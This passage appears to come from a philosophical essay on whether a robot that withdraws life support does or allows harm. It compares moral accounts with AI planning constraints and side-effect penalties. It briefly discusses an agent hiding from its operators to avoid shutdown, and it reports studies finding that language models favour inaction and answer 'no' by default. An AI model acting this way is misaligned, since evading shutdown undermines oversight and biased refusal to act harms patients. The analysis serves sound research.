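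- **Pump:** The robot has been squeezing a hand pump every few seconds. It stops squeezing.
- **Own Machine:** The robot connected the patient to its own ventilator, which runs on its battery. It switches the ventilator off.
- **Patient's Machine:** The robot connected the patient to a ventilator that he owns, which runs on electricity he pays for. It switches the ventilator off.
- **Stranger's Machine:** A stranger connected the patient to the stranger's own ventilator and left. The robot switches the ventilator off.

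Assume for now that a robot can own things as a person can. On Bennett's account, we consider all the ways the robot could have moved when it stopped. Few of those movements would have squeezed the pump, so the fact that it did not squeeze is negative, and the robot allows the death in Pump. Few would have pressed a switch either, so in the other three cases the fact that it pressed the switch is positive, and the robot does harm. The abstention test gives the same verdicts for a different reason. If the robot had not exercised its agency at all at that moment, the patient in Pump would still have died, but each ventilator would have kept running.

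On Foot's account, the robot allows harm in all four cases, by forbearing to prevent the death in Pump and by removing a barrier in the other three. Barry and Øverland agree about Pump but would classify the other three as enabling, because there the robot acts and no complete causal process links its action to the death.

McMahan's verdicts depend on who provided the aid and whether it needs more from its provider. In Pump and Own Machine, the robot provided the aid and has to keep supplying effort or battery power, so by stopping it merely allows the death. In Patient's Machine, the aid is already working and needs nothing more from the robot, so switching it off is doing harm. Switching off the aid in Stranger's Machine is also doing harm, because the robot neither provided the aid nor acts for the person who did.

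Woollard's account gives the same verdicts as McMahan's. In Pump and Own Machine, the patient dies because of a negative fact about the robot's body or equipment. In the other two cases, the patient loses a barrier that belongs to him, because a ventilator that a stranger meant him to use counts as his. If the stranger had lent the ventilator to the robot to use as it liked, the robot would merely allow the death by switching the ventilator off.

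| Account | Pump | Own Machine | Patient's Machine | Stranger's Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett | Allows | Does | Does | Does |
| Abstention test | Allows | Does | Does | Does |
| Foot | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| McMahan | Allows | Allows | Does | Does |
| Woollard | Allows | Allows | Does | Does |
| Barry and Øverland | Allows | Enables | Enables | Enables |

The accounts agree only about Pump. They disagree most about Own Machine, the case of the four most like a hospital deciding to switch off its own ventilator.

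If a designer used Bennett's verdicts to forbid the robot to do harm, a robot that pumped by hand could stop at any time, but one that connected the patient to its ventilator could never disconnect him. Oddly, a robot would keep more freedom by using the less reliable method. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu call it absurd to think that one may never withdraw aid that one was free not to supply.

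### Aid that lapses and aid that lasts

Planning software reproduces this difference if the modeller represents the aid in Pump as lapsing and the aid in Own Machine as lasting. Under Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm rule, a plan fails if replacing some of its actions with the empty action would have avoided a harm in its final state.

For Pump, the modeller can include a "squeeze" action and an outside event that kills the patient at any step when the robot does not squeeze. Suppose the plan is to squeeze twice and then do nothing. Leaving out a squeeze would only make the patient die sooner, so the plan passes. For Own Machine, the modeller can use a variable that stays "on" until the robot performs a "switch off" action. If the plan is to wait twice and then switch off, leaving out the last action would keep the patient alive, so the plan fails.

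But another model of the same ventilator is also correct. Its control software may send the motor a hundred commands a second, and the air stops when the commands stop. If a modeller treats each command as an action, Own Machine becomes a version of Pump, and the rule permits the robot to stop sending commands.

The modeller also has to decide what happens physically when the robot does nothing. Suppose the ventilator runs only while the robot holds down a lever that would otherwise spring up. Some robot arms lock in position when they receive no command, while others go limp. If the arm locks, the robot has to act to release the lever, and the plan fails. If the arm goes limp, the robot releases the lever by doing nothing, and the plan passes. Whether the robot does harm would then depend on the type of motor.

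The rule also discourages trying a treatment to see whether it works. If the robot never connects the patient to a ventilator, its plan passes, because there is nothing to leave out. If it connects him for a day and then disconnects him, its plan fails, although he lives a day longer. But its plan passes if it connects him to a ventilator that stops by itself after a day and then doesn't restart it, even though he gets exactly the same air as when the robot disconnects him.

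### Relieving a harm and bringing it back

Some aid removes a harm that was there at the start. Suppose a patient is in pain, the robot relieves it with a lasting nerve block, and later the robot reverses the block. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed a rule that would permit this. They were concerned about software agents that might, for example, delete irreplaceable files when told to free up disk space. Their constraint dont-disturb(C) requires that, for every step j of a plan:

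if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

Here W₀ is the initial state of the world and Wⱼ is its state after action j. Let C be "the patient is free of pain". C is false at the start, so the plan meets the condition whatever the robot does. When an action threatens to violate a constraint, Weld and Etzioni's planner checks whether the bad effect already held at the start, and may add the action if it did. The patient was in pain at the start, so the planner may add the action that brings the pain back.

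Their weaker constraint, restore(C), requires only that the agent put things back by the end of the plan. It also permits the pain to return, which Lindner and colleagues' rule forbids.

Weld and Etzioni had a good reason to compare each state with the initial state. If a user wants certain files kept private, the agent must not make any of them readable, but it need not protect a file that was already readable. Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the agent's actions change anything, so an agent that does nothing satisfies every constraint of this kind, and the constraints can never conflict.

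The start is the moment when the agent receives a command. If a single command covers both relieving the pain and reversing the block, the robot may bring the pain back. If a nurse gives one command to relieve the pain and another an hour later to reverse the block, the patient is already comfortable when the second command arrives, so dont-disturb forbids the robot to bring the pain back. This difference does not seem to matter morally. Lindner and colleagues' rule forbids the robot to bring the pain back in both cases, provided that the relief lasts by itself. If the robot has to renew the relief with regular doses, their rule permits it to stop.

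Neither rule distinguishes ending relief from inflicting the same harm again. Suppose the robot has been suppressing an infection with a device of its own. It could remove the device, or it could cure the infection and then infect the patient again. Dont-disturb permits both, and Lindner and colleagues' rule forbids both. McMahan and Woollard could say that the robot allows harm if it removes its own device but does harm if it infects the patient again.

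A patient may also suffer while aid is temporarily stopped. Lindner and colleagues' rule does not count this suffering if it is over by the end of the plan. They suggest that a modeller who wants to count it can add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true afterward.

### The period over which we count

The time window affects Bennett's count here, as it did for the robot beside the vehicle. Suppose the robot in Own Machine chooses one of five actions at each step, and one of them, "off", is fatal and irreversible. At a single step, only one option in five leads to death, so the fact that the robot switches the ventilator off, if it does, is positive.

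Over four steps, the robot has 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of actions. Of these, 4⁴ = 256 never include "off", and the other 369, or 59 per cent, include it at least once and so are fatal. If an agent merely allows an outcome when more than half of its options would lead to it, the robot now merely allows the death. Over n steps, the share of fatal sequences is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

The table compares this with two other arrangements. In one, the robot has an "on" action that restarts the ventilator, and the patient dies only if the ventilator is off at the end of the period. In the other, the robot has to choose "squeeze" at every step to keep him alive.

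| Arrangement | 1 step | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Off" is irreversible | 20% | 59% | 89% |
| "On" can reverse "off" | 20% | 44% | just under 50% |
| The robot must squeeze at every step | 80% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

If the robot can reverse "off", the share never reaches half, so the fact never becomes negative. A restart button that the robot never uses can therefore change the verdict. Counting from before the aid began has a greater effect. Suppose the robot has to choose "connect" at the first of four steps and avoid "off" at the next three. The patient then survives in only 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 10 per cent, of the sequences. If the count starts at the first step, the robot merely allows the death when it switches off the aid.

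Woollard would count the possibilities for the relevant fact about the robot instead of those for the patient's death, but the verdict then depends on how we describe that fact. "The robot switched off at some point" is true of 59 per cent of the four-step sequences, while "the robot chose 'off' at the third step" is true of 20 per cent. Bennett considers a single moment, which avoids the problem for one press of a switch but not for a planner that commits to all four steps at once.

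### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, have faced a similar choice of comparison. They wanted agents to avoid unnecessary damage without a list of everything that might count as damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

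r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and d measures how much the resulting state differs from a baseline state s′. The number β sets the weight of that difference. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

One baseline is the starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Under most penalties that used this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change.

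A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested it by placing a vase on a moving belt. The vase would break when it reached the end, and the agent earned a reward for taking it off. Under several penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline state.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline to prevent this, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The vase is now safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. None of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline led the agent to put the vase back.

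The table below shows the result each baseline gives in each of the four cases, assuming that the patient was alive when the robot started work and that the measure d counts his death as a loss.

| Baseline | Pump | Own Machine | Patient's Machine | Stranger's Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Robot never acted | None | None | None | Penalty |
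| Robot does nothing now | None | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

The starting-state baseline does not distinguish between doing and allowing harm. The never-acted baseline resembles the test in which we imagine the agent absent, and penalizes the robot only for ending aid that someone else provided. It therefore addresses McMahan's question about who provided the aid, but not his question about whether the aid still needs its provider. The third baseline gives the same results as the abstention test. The two are closely alike because Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

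The measure can also make giving aid costly. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of extra goals and penalize any change in how well it could achieve them, whether the change is a loss or a gain:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i after the action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose there is one extra goal, worth 10 if the patient is alive and 0 if he is dead. In Own Machine, switching off brings a penalty of 10 and waiting brings none. In Pump, each squeeze brings a penalty of 10 and stopping brings none, so the robot scores higher by letting the patient die unless its reward for squeezing is large enough. Under the never-acted baseline, the robot would receive a penalty of 10 in both cases at every step while the patient remained alive.

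A measure that counted only losses would not penalize squeezing. Turner and colleagues decided against such a measure because of what an agent might do to avoid being shut down. If doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown, hiding from its operators would count as a gain, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding. Penalizing gains as well is meant to make the agent accept shutdown, but it also penalizes the agent for keeping someone alive.

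The comparison must also include later outcomes, since the patient is still alive just after the robot switches the ventilator off. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen if the agent took its latest action and then did nothing with what would happen if it skipped that action and did nothing. This works for Own Machine but makes the problem with Pump worse, because if the robot stops squeezing after this step, the patient will die whether or not it squeezes now.

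Krakovna and colleagues noticed a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so an agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty. Similarly, a robot that breaks the patient's arm while pumping might get almost no penalty, because the patient would soon have died if it had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default for the car, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one for every task. For Pump, the corresponding default would be to keep squeezing. The robot would then get a penalty for stopping, but only because the designer had already decided that it should continue.

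Later proposals change the comparison or rely on rewards as well as penalties. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a baseline that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand control to a human at any step. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over control. If a nurse would have kept squeezing the pump, a robot that stops squeezing it does worse than this baseline.

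*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalizing an agent for what it does, never for what it omits, and rewarding it for the outcome. When the researchers used the penalty without the outcome reward, the agent avoided penalties by doing nothing useful, and task success fell to zero in every run. In Pump, the robot's incentive to keep squeezing therefore has to come from the reward, because the penalty does not provide one.

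### When the agent created the need

So far, the robot has played no part in causing the patient's need for aid. Suppose instead that it gave him the wrong drug, which made his lungs fail, and that it has kept him alive ever since. It is then like Hanna's poisoner, whose failure to warn the man about to drink the tea seemed worse than merely letting him die but not as bad as killing him.

In Persson's case Spasm, an agent feels a spasm starting in her finger, which is on the trigger of a gun. Unless she suppresses the spasm, the gun will kill Vic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Persson thinks that a defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing must decide whether to give special weight to what people do now, or to the difference between their own agency and everything outside it. If only present conduct has special weight, the agent in Spasm merely allows a death.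 If people's own agency has special weight no matter when they exercised it, the poisoner has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the poisoning.

Persson is satisfied with neither view. He sees no reason why the present should matter so much, and he thinks it self-indulgent to care more about one's own violations of people's rights than about everyone else's. He also denies that it can matter morally whether a twitch comes from inside or outside one's body. But Hanna's examples seem to require giving some weight to both considerations.

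A designer can build either view into a planner. If the planner starts a new task after the poisoning, the poisoned tea is part of the initial state, and doing nothing passes the do-no-harm rule, as it would for a bystander. If the planner keeps its earlier actions in the plan, "poison the tea, then do nothing" fails because leaving out the poison would have saved the man, while "poison the tea, then warn him" passes.

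Keeping the earlier actions gives the result Hanna wants when the poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. The plan that ends with the warning passes, since the strangers would have drowned whichever of its actions she had left out. The plan that saves the strangers fails. But if she can deliver the warning only by driving over an unconscious person, the rule gives no guidance, because her plan fails whether or not she drives. Hanna thinks that she clearly must not drive.

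Discarding the earlier actions would create a loophole. A robot could set the ventilator to stop in an hour and then start a new task, in which the stop would count as an outside event. The robot could still cancel the timer, but the rule would allow it to do nothing. The record therefore has to include at least the earlier actions whose effects have not yet occurred.

In Allergy, the drug will kill the patient just as soon as his disease would without it. Persson and Savulescu use the case to argue that letting oneself kill is not always harder to justify than letting someone die. They think that if leaving the drug running would be slightly better for the patient, the doctors should leave it running, even though they will then have killed him by starting it.

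They then suppose that the doctors have to give each dose themselves. If the doctors may leave an automatic machine running, it seems they may also give a last dose by hand, which is very close to a lethal injection. This case reverses the difference between Pump and Own Machine, because here the automatic equipment makes letting the patient die of the drug an omission. But the patient would have died at the same time anyway, so the argument does not show that doctors may give a lethal injection to someone who would otherwise live for years.

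Charlotte Unruh has argued that such cases only seem unusual. People often have to decide whether to prevent harm that their own earlier conduct would otherwise cause, as when they decide how much to do about climate change after years of emitting carbon dioxide.

### Machines, designers and users

The verdicts on Own Machine assumed that the robot can own a ventilator. Suppose instead that the hospital owns both the robot and the ventilator. McMahan lets one agent act on another's behalf, so if the hospital orders the robot to switch off the ventilator, the robot still merely allows the death. On Woollard's account, the verdict depends on whose conduct we judge. If we treat the robot as an extension of the hospital, the hospital withdraws its own equipment and merely allows the death. The robot does harm if we treat it as a separate agent, because the hospital is then a third party that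 has assigned the ventilator to the patient.

Woollard suggested that driverless cars may call for new conventions on this point, and compares several views of what machines are. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than people, because the machines lack the conscious beliefs and desires needed to act for reasons. But they think that deploying a machine that will kill someone is almost as wrong as killing that person oneself. Woollard is unsure whether they would say the same of someone who fails to program a machine not to kill.

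Sven Nyholm argues that if people can adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, the machine acts under their supervision. We can then assign responsibility for its behavior much as we do between superiors and subordinates. On this view, the robot's conduct would be easier to attribute to the hospital as long as the hospital keeps this control.

A supervisor might watch the robot reach for the switch and not stop it because she wants the ventilator for someone else. Quinn's exception for the train passenger, who could stop the train but wants it to run on, implies that she would kill the patient. Woollard objects with the case of a man who sees a log rolling towards his enemy and could stop it with a stone, but does nothing because he wants his enemy hurt. He has both control and intention, yet he seems only to allow the harm. Woollard thinks that whether the supervisor kills the patient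 depends on whether people identify her with the machine, as they identify a driver with a car.

Even if everyone agrees on the classification, a machine may not have the same permissions as a person. Woollard distinguishes defences of the doctrine that appeal to victims, to agents, or, like her own, to both. As Kamm noted in 2020, a defence based on the victim's moral status applies to machines too, so it gives the robot and a nurse the same reason not to switch off Patient's Machine.

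In Pump, by contrast, all six accounts imply that the robot merely allows the death. A human nurse who had been pumping for two days might be permitted to stop, which Woollard would explain by the nurse's authority over her own body. The robot probably has no such authority, so it may have to keep squeezing even though stopping would only allow harm. The robot's owners may object that they need it elsewhere, but for Woollard this gives them a much weaker permission than the nurse's. The robot's programmer cannot claim the nurse's permission either, because programming the robot requires choosing one response or the other anyway.

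### How language models judge acts and omissions

A designer might instead leave the decision to a language model. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder 2025) tested how such models judge acts and omissions. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study compared the models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people chosen to represent the US population. In the dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better overall result, the models usually endorsed inaction, and preferred it more strongly than people did.

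A second study, with 490 people, found the same preference and another bias. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could change which course of action the model recommended. People did not show this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in the models when the researchers used more realistic dilemmas, but that people showed neither bias in those dilemmas.

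If these results carry over to the withdrawal of aid, a model's preference for inaction would favor leaving the ventilator on in Own Machine and ceasing to squeeze in Pump. Its tendency to answer "no" could override that preference. The model would tend to keep the patient alive if asked whether to switch the ventilator off, but to let him die if asked whether to keep it running.

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the size of the biases may have changed. Small differences in presentation can also distort such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". To find out what a model would do in Own Machine, a hospital would have to ask about both switching off and continuing, and vary the labels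 and order of the options.
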